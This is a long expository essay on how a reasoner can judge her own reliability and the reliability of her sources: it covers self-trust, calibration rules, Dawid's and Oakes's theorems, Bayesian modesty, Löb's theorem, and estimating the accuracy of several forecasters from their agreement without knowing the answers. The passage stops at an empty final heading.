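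Externalists hold that a person need not be able to defend her faculties. Reliabilists say it is enough that the faculties are in fact reliable, and they treat books the same way. If an almanac is nearly perfect on sunrise times and no better than chance on January temperatures, its reader is justified in believing the sunrise times but not the temperatures. But she can't tell which beliefs are justified by inspecting them, and Roxanne's case shows how easily a reliabilist can let her conclude that the source is reliable. Reliabilism also doesn't settle how confident she should be. A memory that is right 85% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time might both count as reliable, but they deserve different confidence.

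Barnett requires prior evidence of reliability for external sources but not for a person's own faculties. Reid treated the two alike, but Barnett thinks Descartes distinguished between them. On Barnett's view, someone who has just opened an almanac clearly needs evidence that it is reliable before she believes it, because it is an external source.

The answer is less clear for beliefs that a reasoner absorbed long ago. Fricker describes how beliefs from the surrounding community can slip in "through the side-door", without conscious scrutiny. Suppose a woman read as a child that red sunsets bring hard frosts, and has since forgotten the book. When the claim comes to mind, she seems to be relying on her memory, an internal faculty. But she can accurately remember a claim that is false, so default trust in memory entitles her at most to believe that she learned it somewhere. She needs a further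 reason to trust the source.

Absorbed beliefs also affect how a person treats new evidence. Fricker points out that someone who learns in childhood to regard certain people as unquestioned authorities will tend to reject evidence against them. She concludes that absorbing beliefs from those around us is not enough for justified belief. This seems right for the almanac reader. The defences of self-trust make a good case for letting her rely on her eyes, memory and reasoning, but any that would also justify trusting the almanac would equally justify trusting a bad one.

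### Does trusting oneself commit one to trusting others?

Foley argues that self-trust leads to trust in other people. He defends epistemic universalism. Fricker interprets this as the view that a person may accept something just because somebody else believes it, unless she has evidence against it or reason to think the other person is unreliable. Under the alternative, epistemic egoism, she needs evidence that the other person is reliable on the subject.

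Foley points out that people get much of what they believe from parents, siblings and teachers, so their belief systems are "saturated with the opinions of others". They also have broadly similar intellectual faculties. If a person trusts beliefs that came from the people around her, and trusts faculties much like theirs, Foley thinks she would be inconsistent not to give those people some trust as well. Zagzebski argues similarly that a person should treat like cases alike.

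Fricker replies that much less follows. She accepts that if certain features explain why one person is reliable, anyone else with those features is probably reliable too. But she argues that the faculties all humans share make people reliable mainly about mundane matters, such as the obvious properties of nearby things. Judging which laptop is best for a small budget depends on training, care and experience. Shared upbringing doesn't support universalism either, because it gives a person reason to trust her schoolmates but not a stranger.

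Foley could instead start from the fact that a person relies on herself, whether or not she believes she is reliable. Fricker objects to this version with the example of someone who escapes a predator by crossing a rotten-looking bridge, the only way over a chasm. That person can later refuse to cross similar bridges when she has a choice, without being inconsistent. Similarly, a person has to rely on her own faculties but can withhold trust from other people.

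The bridge example is a good answer to universalism, but it does not refute a narrower version of Foley's point. If a woman thinks her opinions about history are reliable and knows they all came from one teacher, she cannot consistently think the teacher unreliable about history. She can restore consistency by trusting the teacher more or by trusting her own opinions less, and Foley's argument gives no reason to prefer either.

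Trusting herself does not commit a person to trusting others if she has never met any. Foley's argument for such a commitment depends on what a person has learned about other people's minds and upbringing, and he does not claim that it would hold in every possible world. Fricker observes that a thinker might use her faculties well and find herself alone, or surrounded by hopelessly unreliable people. Someone who is alone also cannot learn how often minds like hers go wrong.

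The almanac reader is not quite alone, because people wrote her almanac. She can apply Foley's point about shared origins to the editors, but she can't use the beliefs she got from them to support trusting them, because she has no separate grounds for trusting those beliefs. Fricker concedes that everyone at first trusts uncritically what others teach. As a result, a person can find evidence for trusting particular people but can never justify her trust in others as a whole. A person can ordinarily check one teacher against what she learned from the rest, but the almanac reader can't do this because she has only one source.

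### Can a person believe that her own judgement is bad?

Evidence that a reasoner's judgement may be impaired can override her default trust in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the one she had planned on. She then notices she is flying at 10,500 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement, and pilots rarely notice when this begins. The altimeter reading gives her a reason to doubt her arithmetic, even though it isn't evidence about her fuel. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings would not have this reason for doubt.

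It is surprisingly hard to say what the pilot should believe about herself. Roy Sorensen considered the extreme case of a person who thinks that she is an anti-expert. Someone is an anti-expert about a claim if either:

- she believes it and it is false; or
- she does not believe it and it is true.

Suppose a woman believes that the winter will be cold, and knows that she believes it. She can be an anti-expert about this only if the winter will not be cold, so calling herself one would commit her to contradicting her own belief. Now suppose that she does not believe the winter will be cold, and knows that too. She can then be an anti-expert only if it will be cold, so calling herself one would commit her to the belief she lacks. She can't consistently call herself an anti-expert in either case, though her neighbour can consistently call her one.

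Andy Egan and Adam Elga extended the result to degrees of confidence and to people whose knowledge of their own beliefs is good but imperfect. In the simplest case, a woman is 99% confident that the winter will be cold and certain that this is her confidence. She must then think there is only a 1% chance that she is wrong, because that is the chance she gives to a winter that isn't cold. If she thought the chance was 5%, she could be at most 95% confident of a cold winter. Dawid proved a related result about a coherent forecaster's forecasts over the long run.

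Someone who believes she is an anti-expert could escape the contradiction by not knowing what she believes, but then she would not know what to correct. Egan and Elga advise her to revise the belief without ever calling herself an anti-expert. She may conclude that she has been one and change her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a past fault gives her no reason to change her present view; she needs to think that something may be wrong now.

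Egan and Elga also discuss a man whose memory is declining and who believes that a certain student's name is Sarah. Taking account of the decline lowers his confidence from 99% to 90%. Suppose he then hears someone call her Kate, which is 20 times more likely if her name isn't Sarah. His confidence falls to about 31%, whereas it would have fallen only to about 83% if he had ignored his decline. The example shows how much an earlier admission of unreliability can matter, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not explain why he should have moved from 99% to 90% in the first place.

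Some philosophers deny that self-doubt must change the original belief. They say that if the pilot's arithmetic was correct, her readings still support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, and she may go on believing it while also believing that her evidence might not support it. Sophie Horowitz argues that this combination has absurd results. The pilot would have to think that she had reached the truth by luck. She could even treat her confidence that she has enough fuel as evidence that the altimeter's warning was misleading, and if she did this on many flights, she could come to think highly of her judgement at altitude without any independent check on it. Horowitz's objection is persuasive because pilots whose arithmetic was wrong could adopt the same policy of ignoring such warnings.

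### Setting confidence by expected reliability

A person can avoid the trap of anti-expertise by setting aside her conclusion and asking how often someone in her position would be right. Roger White stated a rule of this kind in 2009, and Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz discussed it in 2015 as "guess calibration". Under this rule, if a person concludes that a claim is true, her confidence in it should equal her prior expected reliability, which she must estimate without relying on that conclusion. If pilots at 10,500 feet get such calculations right 70% of the time, and the pilot knows nothing else about her own condition, she should be 70% confident that she has enough fuel.

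Sliwa and Horowitz object to guess calibration with a story about Anton and Ana, who have the same evidence about a claim q. Anton evaluates the evidence correctly and concludes that q is true. Ana makes a mistake and concludes that q is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. Guess calibration requires Anton to be 60% confident that q is true and Ana to be 60% confident that it is false. On this rule they are equally rational, although only Anton understood the evidence.

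Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose evidential calibration. When the evidence favours q, a person's confidence in q should equal the prior expected reliability of her educated guess, which is the probability that the answer she considers most likely is correct. Anton should still be 60% confident in q, but so should Ana, because the evidence favours q regardless of how she interprets it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Ana cannot follow this rule. She thinks the evidence favours not-q, and the news about her reliability does not show her that this is wrong. Evidential calibration may describe what an ideal judge would think, but Ana needs a rule she can apply with the judgement she has.

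The rules also differ in how well they calibrate people. Suppose 1,000 people face different questions in Ana and Anton's condition, and 600 of them reach the right answer. If they all follow guess calibration, they are 60% confident in their answers, and 60% of those answers are true. Now suppose they could all follow evidential calibration, and the evidence points to the truth in 95% of cases. They would still be 60% confident, but 95% of their answers would be true, making them badly underconfident. Guess calibration therefore matches confidence to accuracy better, even though it treats good and bad reasoners alike.

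Both rules share a weakness. If Anton's expected reliability is 60% on an easy question and on a hard one, the rules require him to be 60% confident in each answer. Like the reader who always states her average accuracy, he is then calibrated but can't tell his good answers from his bad ones.

### Correcting confidence with a calibration curve

Sherrilyn Roush's rule, from 2009, makes use of how confident a person was to begin with. To follow it, she looks up that confidence on her calibration curve. Let P stand for her own confidence and PR for objective probability. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is:

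P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

If a reasoner is x confident in a claim, and the claim has an objective probability of y when she is x confident in it, she should change her confidence to y.

Suppose a woman has checked many of her winter forecasts against a thermometer. Her forecasts were true 75% of the time when she was 95% confident, 70% of the time when she was 80% confident, and 65% of the time when she was 60% confident. If this record is a good guide to the coming winter, she should lower her confidence to 75% when she is 95% confident that it will be cold, and raise it to 65% when she is 60% confident. This correction doesn't change which forecasts she is most confident in, so she keeps whatever ability she had to tell true forecasts from false ones.

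She should make the correction only once, because the curve describes the opinions she forms before she thinks about her record. After moving from 95% to 75%, she should not look up 75% on the same curve and correct herself again.

Roush derives the rule from the assumptions that a rational person's degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability and must match what she takes the objective probabilities to be. For example, anyone who knows that a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads should be 30% confident of heads. Suppose a woman is 95% confident that the winter will be cold, and the objective probability of a cold winter when she is that confident is 75%. Since she is that confident, the objective probability is 75%, and she should lower her confidence to match.

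The rule also lets her doubt herself without contradiction. She can be 95% confident of a cold winter, be almost certain that this is her confidence, and still think that such confidence probably goes with a 75% chance of being right. This is coherent because her confidence and the objective probability are different quantities, and because she is not completely certain of both her confidence and her curve. The rule still requires her to correct the mismatch.

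A reasoner will usually be unsure how often her opinions at a given level of confidence are true. If she thinks the opinions she holds with 95% confidence are equally likely to be true 75% or 55% of the time, she should average the two figures and be 65% confident in each such opinion. Good evidence about her record will therefore change her confidence much more than a weak hint of unreliability. If she knew that her confident opinions were always false, she could learn the truth by believing the opposite.

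Of the three rules, Roush's is the most useful to someone who has kept a record. Ana could follow it without knowing what the evidence supports, and Anton could be more confident in his answer to an easy question than in his answer to a hard one. But it requires more information than the others, because a person needs a separate estimate for each level of confidence she uses.

### What can a reasoner do without a track record?

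All three rules start from an estimate of reliability. Anton and Ana got theirs from someone who knew how often people in their condition were right, and the woman with the thermometer got hers by observing the weather. An almanac reader who has never checked a forecast, and knows nobody who has, has neither kind of evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this problem for evidential calibration. Under this rule, a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable can't build up a perfect record by marking his own diagnoses correct, because he must hold each diagnosis with only as much confidence as his expected reliability allows. But according to the entry, it is unclear whether the rule also stops someone who begins with no evidence about his reliability.

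Such a doctor can avoid bootstrapping by settling on a definite figure for his expected reliability, say 70%, and holding every diagnosis with 70% confidence. As with Barnett's barometer, his unchecked diagnoses will not change that figure. But he had no evidence for choosing 70% over 55% or 95%.

He might try to choose neutrally by treating every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally probable, which gives an average of 50%. On yes-or-no questions he would be 50% confident in every answer, and his own reasoning could never persuade him of anything. If he extended this to all his reasoning, he would have to be just as unsure of the calculation that produced the 50%. The figure is also arbitrary. On a question with four possible answers, the same procedure makes him 50% confident in whichever answer he picks, although someone who knew nothing and treated the four answers as equally probable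 would be 25% confident in each.

Default trust lets him avoid the collapse, but it does not determine how confident he should be. To estimate his reliability, he has to rely on some reasoning that he is not currently doubting, and Foley and Wright give him good grounds for doing so. However, Foley's argument shows only that he may use his faculties, and Wright's only that he may take their soundness for granted. Neither argument gives him a reason to be 80% confident rather than 99%. They are even less help with beliefs he took from a single textbook, since his faculties could be excellent while half the textbook was false.

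He could look for signs of good judgement that do not require a record, such as having slept well, having checked each step or finding the answer obvious. These are useful only if they correlate with being right. Somebody had to compare diagnoses with outcomes to learn that tired doctors make more mistakes. A person who has never seen such a comparison, or heard of one from a source he has reason to trust, cannot tell how far to trust his feeling that an answer is obvious.

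Two careful people in this position can therefore disagree about their own reliability, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Suppose one almanac reader starts out expecting 90% of her answers to be right and another expects 60%. Each holds her estimate about as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers. If neither ever learns an outcome, their estimates will still be 90% and 60% after a lifetime of forecasts. If each instead checks 100 answers and finds 70 right, the first reader's estimate falls to about 72% and the second's rises to about 69%.

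## Can a coherent reasoner discover that it is badly calibrated?

The two almanac readers who expected 90% and 60% of their answers to be right can both be coherent, meaning that their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defended this standard by showing that if a person's degrees of confidence break those laws, she will regard each bet in some set as fair, even though together the bets will lose her money whatever happens.

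A Bayesian is a coherent reasoner who starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every course that events might take. Each observation rules out some of those courses, and she keeps the probabilities of the rest in the same proportions to one another.

A coherent reasoner's opinions may still not fit the world. In a comment published with Dawid's 1982 paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. She is coherent, but she will probably soon see weather she was certain would not happen. Most bad forecasters make less obvious mistakes, and it is less clear that a coherent one could notice them.

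### A forecaster who learns every outcome

Dawid proved a theorem about a forecaster who states, each day, the probability of some event on the next day, such as rain. It has three conditions:

- All her forecasts come from a single prior, which she updates on what she has seen.
- Before each forecast she knows the outcomes of all the earlier ones.
- Anyone who tests her must decide whether to count a day using only information available the day before.

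Testers may count only Mondays, only days that follow a storm, or only days for which she forecast about 30%. They may not wait to see the weather and then count only the dry days. Let p be the share of the counted days on which it rained, and m her average forecast for those days. According to her own prior, if the number of counted days grows without limit, then:

Pr(p − m → 0) = 1

If the testers count the days with forecasts very close to 30%, for example, she is certain that the share of rainy days among them will end up very close to 30%. The same holds for every other level of confidence she keeps using, so she is certain she will be well calibrated in the long run.

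The proof treats her errors as winnings in a fair game. Her error on a counted day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus her forecast. Before the day comes, she expects this error to be zero, because otherwise she would have made a different forecast. Testers cannot change that expectation by choosing days in advance, just as a gambler cannot make a fair game profitable by using past results to decide which rounds to play. Over n counted days, the standard deviation of her average error is at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. Dawid uses a standard theorem about fair games to show that, with probability 1, the average error converges to zero.

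All these probabilities come from the forecaster's own prior, which may be wrong. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who assumes that rain has the same unknown chance every day, whatever happened the day before. If she starts by treating all values of that chance as equally probable, then after r rainy days out of n she should forecast rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose it rains on 80% of the days that follow a rainy day and on 20% of the days that follow a dry one. Half of all days will be rainy, and her forecasts will settle near 50%, so she will look well calibrated overall. But her forecasts will be about 30 percentage points too low after rainy days and 30 too high after dry ones. She will never correct this, because yesterday's weather is irrelevant under every hypothesis she considers possible.

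### Why Dawid thought the theorem damaging

Dawid also considers a forecaster who each day names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. If the maximum is above her figure on 80 days out of 100, an observer would conclude that she guesses too low. By her own prior, the chance of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. But when she named each figure, she already knew about her earlier misses and still thought the maximum was equally likely to be above or below it. If she is coherent, she must think the same about tomorrow's figure.

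A forecaster might try to correct her forecasts with a calibration curve, as Roush later recommended. Dawid objects that she would then be giving one event two different probabilities. That is coherent if the two are based on different information, but she already had her track record when she made the original forecast. Roush's rule avoids this objection only when a person's initial opinion is not based on her track record.

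Correcting every opinion with one curve can also make coherent probabilities incoherent. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) proved in *A cautionary note on global recalibration* that if each corrected probability depends only on the original number, a coherent set of probabilities stays coherent only if the correction changes nothing. The woman who checked her winter forecasts found that when she was 80% confident, she was right 70% of the time. Suppose she is certain that the first frost will come on one of five days, all equally likely. She is 80% confident that it will not come on Monday, and the curve lowers this to 70%, which leaves 30% for Monday. The same correction gives each of the other days 30%, so the total is 150% instead of 100%.

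A correction that depends on the subject can avoid this. Kadane and Fischhoff give the example of a forecaster who predicts rain too often. She can lower an 80% forecast of rain to 70% and raise the matching 20% forecast of no rain to 30%. They add that people's numbers are often not coherent probabilities to begin with, so a general correction might still improve them. They also say it could make them worse, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

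Dawid's theorem conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything possible. Dawid accepts exceptions for events that can safely be ignored, such as a dart hitting one exact mathematical point. Miscalibration can't safely be ignored, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated. Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

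Dawid compares the forecaster to a computer system for medical diagnosis. Doctors use such a system tentatively, and they modify or discard it if its probabilities clearly don't match what happens to patients. Dawid thinks a person should treat her own prior the same way. He admits that this is incoherent and that the replacement isn't guaranteed to be better calibrated.

Kadane accepted the theorem but found the forecaster's certainty reasonable, because it concerns an infinitely distant future, when she expects to have learned everything that can be learned about the next day's rain. No finite run of bad forecasts contradicts that certainty. He also pointed out that nobody could write down a complete prior, because a forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and new meteorological theory and decide in advance how each would change her mind.

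This last point suggests that real people have less of a problem than Dawid's forecaster. Their stated probabilities roughly approximate a prior they have never worked out, and a poor record is a good reason to revise the approximation. But the laws of probability do not determine how they should revise it.

Dawid saw one possible way to reconcile calibration with coherence, which was to find a prior that would be well calibrated whatever happened. He thought this doubtful but not impossible. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, published three years later, proved that it is impossible. For any prior, he constructs weather that defeats it. If the forecast probability of rain is x, the actual chance is:

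- x + ½, when x is at most ½;
- 1 − x, when x is more than ½.

The actual chance of rain never equals the forecast. When the forecaster says 30%, the chance is 80%, and when she says 70%, it is 30%. If she keeps saying 30%, it will rain on about 80% of those days.

This can happen even if the weather does not respond to anyone's forecasts. Her prior and the earlier weather determine each forecast, so under Oakes's rule the chance of rain depends only on the weather so far. Real weather is unlikely to follow this rule. The proof shows only that no prior guarantees calibration. It does not cover methods that adjust forecasts to feedback partly at random, because the rule works only if the forecasts can be predicted from the earlier weather.

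### A reasoner who never learns the outcomes

Unlike Dawid's forecaster, who sees every result, many people with narrow experience see none. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives the corresponding result for them, which applies to exchangeable events, meaning events whose order makes no difference to the person's probabilities. Without outcome feedback, she expects to be well calibrated on a set of such events if and only if she regards them as independent, which here means that learning how some of them turned out would not change her confidence in the others.

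Claims from a single source usually fail this condition. Consider a reader with one source, which she thinks is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. A good source makes true claims 95% of the time and a bad one 35% of the time. She cannot tell the claims apart in quality, and she thinks that their errors are unrelated once it is settled which kind of source she has. Her confidence in each claim should be:

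0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.89

Of 1,000 claims she reads, about 950 will be true if the source is good and about 350 if it is bad. Chance will rarely move the first figure by more than 15 or the second by more than 30. Like the reader who settled on 65% for an almanac of unknown quality, she can be almost certain that she is miscalibrated. She is about 6 points underconfident if the source is good and about 54 points overconfident if it is bad.

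She still has no reason to change her answer. The possible errors, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out:

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 54 = 0

If she raised her confidence to 95% because the source is probably good, she would expect a slightly worse Brier score, 0.102 instead of 0.098. So a coherent reasoner without feedback can know that she is miscalibrated but be unable to correct it, because she does not know whether she is overconfident or underconfident.

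Feedback would help her because each outcome is evidence about the source, and so about all its other claims. The table shows how her confidence would change if she could check a few of those claims.

| Claims checked | Probability that the source is good | Confidence in the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| One true | 96% | 93% |
| One false | 41% | 60% |
| Two false | 5% | 38% |
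| Nine true, one false | 99.98% | 95% |
| Four true, six false | 0.01% | 35% |

After ten checks she will usually be close to the right figure if her source is one of the two kinds she has allowed for. But if its claims are true 60% of the time, the false ones will count so heavily against the "good" hypothesis that her confidence will settle near 35%. She could check 10,000 claims, find that about 6,000 were true, and remain 35% confident in the next, because she gave no probability to a source of that kind. A prior that covered every reliability from 0% to 100% would avoid this mistake, but someone who has met only one source has little evidence for deciding which possibilities to include.

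Independence can fail even for unrelated questions. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argues that a person who is unsure of her own calibration will never regard any two events as independent. If she learns that her estimate of the height of the Eiffel Tower was far too low, she has some reason to doubt her estimate of the freezing point of mercury, because she made both estimates.

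A coherent person who doubts her own calibration therefore need not expect to do well on a quiz without feedback, and a poor result does not show that she was incoherent. Kadane and Lichtenstein nevertheless suspected that psychologists' findings of widespread overconfidence were valid, although nobody had tested whether the people in those experiments regarded the questions as independent. Their suspicion is reasonable, because bad luck with a source could explain one person's overconfidence but is a poor explanation for most people's, unless they all relied on the same source. However, Kadane and Lichtenstein thought that training people to be calibrated might be a misplaced effort.

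### Must a Bayesian be certain of reaching the truth?

Dawid's result resembles an older theorem by Joseph Doob, which applies to a Bayesian considering a hypothesis that an endless stream of data would settle. Under Doob's conditions, she must give probability 1 to her confidence approaching 100% if the hypothesis is true and zero if it is false. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argues that such theorems make arrogance compulsory.

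In one of Belot's problems, a reasoner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. She must judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block of digits forever. She succeeds if her confidence eventually reaches the correct side of 50% and stays there. No finite stretch of digits settles the question, because it could be the beginning of a periodic sequence or of one that never repeats. Belot calls her open-minded if, whatever she has seen, further digits could still move her confidence to either side of 50%.

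It is easy to keep such a reasoner changing her mind for ever. Someone could show her 010101… until she thinks the sequence is probably periodic, then irregular digits until she thinks it probably is not. He could then repeat everything she has seen so far, as one long block, until she again thinks it is probably periodic, then return to irregular digits, and so on.

Belot argues that failure is typical, in a sense taken from topology, even though the reasoner's own prior gives it probability zero. Imagine a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits, of any length, to a sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. If the reasoner is open-minded, the second player can use every turn to push her confidence above 50% and then below it. She then fails on the finished sequence whatever the first player does,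 so the sequences on which she succeeds form a negligible set.

Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain of success, not that they fail, since any open-minded method fails on typical sequences. A person might reasonably adopt a prior because it seems well suited to a problem and still think it might mislead her, but a coherent Bayesian cannot think so. The same objection applies to Dawid's theorem, since every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated but fails to be on typical sequences.

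A Bayesian might answer that the sequences on which she fails are far-fetched, like the hypothesis that she is a brain in a vat, and deserve probability zero. Belot replies that observation cannot rule out sceptical hypotheses of that kind. In his problem, by contrast, the digits eventually refute every false hypothesis about which sequence she is seeing.

His use of "typical" is more questionable. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) objects that his topological standard requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. By that standard, the share of 1s so far in a typical sequence keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. Few people would expect this of the weather or a coin. The objection removes much of the reason to expect failure, but it does not explain why a reasoner must give failure zero probability.

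### Modesty without countable additivity

In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians, including de Finetti, require this only for finite lists, so they can accept a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has probability zero, although one is certain to win. Without countable additivity, the convergence theorem no longer holds in general, and a reasoner may coherently expect not to converge.

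A machine that prints a 0 or a 1 every minute can illustrate this. The machine is one of two types, which the reasoner thinks equally likely. Type A prints 1 about 90% of the time until a secret minute, and about 10% of the time from then on. Type B does the reverse. A lottery over all the whole numbers chose the secret minute. The reasoner wants to know whether the long-run share of 1s will be 90%, which is true only of type B.

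At any stage only finitely many minutes have passed, and the probability that the secret minute was one of them is zero, so she is always certain that the switch is still to come. But it comes after some finite time. If the machine is of type B, it will then print mostly 1s for ever, and she will become ever more certain that she has a type A machine that has not yet switched. She will be wrong about the long run, and she could have foreseen this before the machine printed its first digit.

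*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) argues that giving failure some chance in this way is not modesty in any useful sense. It calls a reasoner's credences, or degrees of confidence, deceptive when they converge to certainty in a falsehood. In Elga's example, which also concerns a long-run share of 90%, this happens with probability 1. The reasoner cannot tell certainty in a falsehood from certainty in a truth. If she has to make a series of decisions that depend on the hypothesis, she will act on her growing certainty each time, just as she would have if she had never given failure any chance.

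This is a strong reply to Elga's example, but it does not cover every way of giving up countable additivity. Gong and colleagues describe a version by Cisewski and colleagues in which the reasoner's confidence stays at 50% whatever she sees, so she never learns the answer but also never becomes certain of the wrong one.

Bayesians who keep countable additivity can also be deceived. Gong and colleagues show that a reasoner who is certain of a hypothesis from the start, and considers no finite stretch of data impossible, will remain certain of it even if it is false. For example, someone who is sure that the share of rainy days will settle to a fixed value will stay sure even if it swings back and forth for ever.

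*For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson, 2015) suggests a different remedy, representing a reasoner's opinion by a set of priors instead of a single one. The reasoner is then more confident in one claim than in another only if every prior in the set gives the first a higher probability. Each prior may assign probability 1 to eventually reaching the correct side of 50%, but there may be no time by which all of them have done so. The reasoner as a whole may therefore never reach the correct side, even if each prior eventually does.

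Weatherson recognises that such a set can be too broad. In one of his examples, no amount of evidence would make the reasoner confident that a sequence is periodic, even if she saw nothing but 0s. He therefore also requires that some possible evidence would make her confident. With that requirement, his proposal seems more promising than Elga's for someone with narrow experience, because she can leave a question open when her evidence does not settle it, without planning to become certain of the wrong answer.

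Belot's problem arises only for hypotheses about an endless sequence. A coherent reasoner can still be modest about what she will know next week or after a hundred observations. The reader with one source, for example, assigned a 10% chance to being badly overconfident.

### What a formal system can prove about itself

Logicians face a related problem with proofs. A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. In 1955 Martin Löb showed how little a system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove about its own soundness. Let □S mean that the system can prove the statement S. Löb's theorem is:

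If the system proves □S → S, then it proves S.

The system can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can prove S itself. If S is a contradiction, the theorem yields Gödel's earlier result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because it can prove everything, so such a proof would be no more reassuring than the accuracy figure printed in the almanac.

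Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, obtain a weaker kind of self-trust with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it receives proofs. The probabilities act as prices for bets, and no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited sum. As a result, if the algorithm assumes it will later give a statement a probability above 80%, it now gives that statement a probability of roughly 80% or more. If its axioms are consistent, it also becomes confident that no short proof from them leads to a contradiction, but it never becomes certain that no proof of any length does. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and they require a steady supply of proofs, much as Dawid's forecaster needs to see the weather.

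## What can agreement and disagreement show when nobody has the answers?

An agent that never learns the correct answers to its questions can still compare the answers it has. If two almanacs give opposite forecasts for the same winter, the agent can tell, without checking the weather, that at least one is wrong. How much more it can learn about reliability from such comparisons depends mainly on how many sources it has and whether their errors are independent.

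### What one set of answers rules out

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, considers a single source that answers ten yes-or-no questions. An evaluation of the source consists of three numbers:

- T, the number of questions whose true answer is "yes";
- Y, the number of those questions that the source got right;
- N, the number of questions with the true answer "no" that it got right.

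Before anyone looks at the source's answers, 286 evaluations are possible.

Suppose the source answered "yes" four times and "no" six times. Then Y is at most 4 and N is at most 6, which leaves 210 evaluations. The numbers must also add up. Every wrong "no" belongs to a question whose true answer is "yes", so:

T = Y + (6 − N)

For example, if T is 7 and only one "no" was right, the other five "no" answers were wrong, and the true answer to those five questions was "yes". That leaves two true "yes" questions, which the source must have answered correctly, so an evaluation that gives it three correct "yes" answers is impossible. Y has five possible values and N has seven, and together they fix T, so 35 evaluations remain.

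Those 35 still include every score from 0 to 10. It would help the reader more to learn from outside that seven of the true answers were "yes". At least three of the source's "no" answers would then have to be wrong, and its score could only be 1, 3, 5 or 7.

### How three independent sources can grade one another

If two sources give the same answers throughout, both could be right about everything or wrong about everything. If they disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30. At least one source must have made 15 or more of these errors, so it is right no more than 85% of the time.

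A reader can learn more if she knows that the sources' errors are independent. Imagine two independent forecasters, Ada and Ben, who answer many yes-or-no questions. Half of the true answers are "yes", and each forecaster is as accurate on those questions as on the others. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, they agree at the rate:

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

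This becomes simpler if b stands for 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. The rate of agreement is then:

(1 + b₁b₂) / 2

If Ada and Ben agree 74% of the time, the product of their b values is 0.48. The two forecasters could be 90% and 80% accurate, both could be about 85% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other 74% accurate. A third independent forecaster, Cleo, adds one unknown accuracy and two new rates of agreement.

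| Pair | Agreement | Product of their b values |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ada and Cleo | 66% | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cleo | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that involve Ada, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves the square of her b value:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Her b value is therefore 0.8, and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo, so the reader has worked out all three accuracies without seeing any correct answers.

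But the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. If the three forecasters were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree at the same rates, because reversing everyone's answers doesn't change who agrees with whom. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) suggests choosing the sign by assuming that most sources do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for weather forecasters, but Raymond could not have made it on his island, because he thought knaves were as common as knights there.

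The method also needs many questions. With only 100, Ben and Cleo could easily agree on 57 instead of 62, and the calculation would then give Ada an accuracy of 102%. With 10,000 questions, equally bad luck would move her estimate by about one percentage point.

The formula can also mislead when sources' accuracy depends on whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Suppose a town has ten snowy days a year, and three people there are asked every day whether it will snow tomorrow. If they always answer "no", they always agree, so the formula implies that they are perfect. They are right about 97% of the time, but they never predict snow.

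Parisi and colleagues avoid this mistake by using covariance, which measures how much two sources' answers vary together. Since these three people never vary their answers, their covariance is zero, and the method gives them no credit. In general, it ranks sources by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the method to estimate the two accuracies separately. The extension needs at least three sources, and it still assumes that errors are independent and most sources do better than chance.

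### When the sources copy one another

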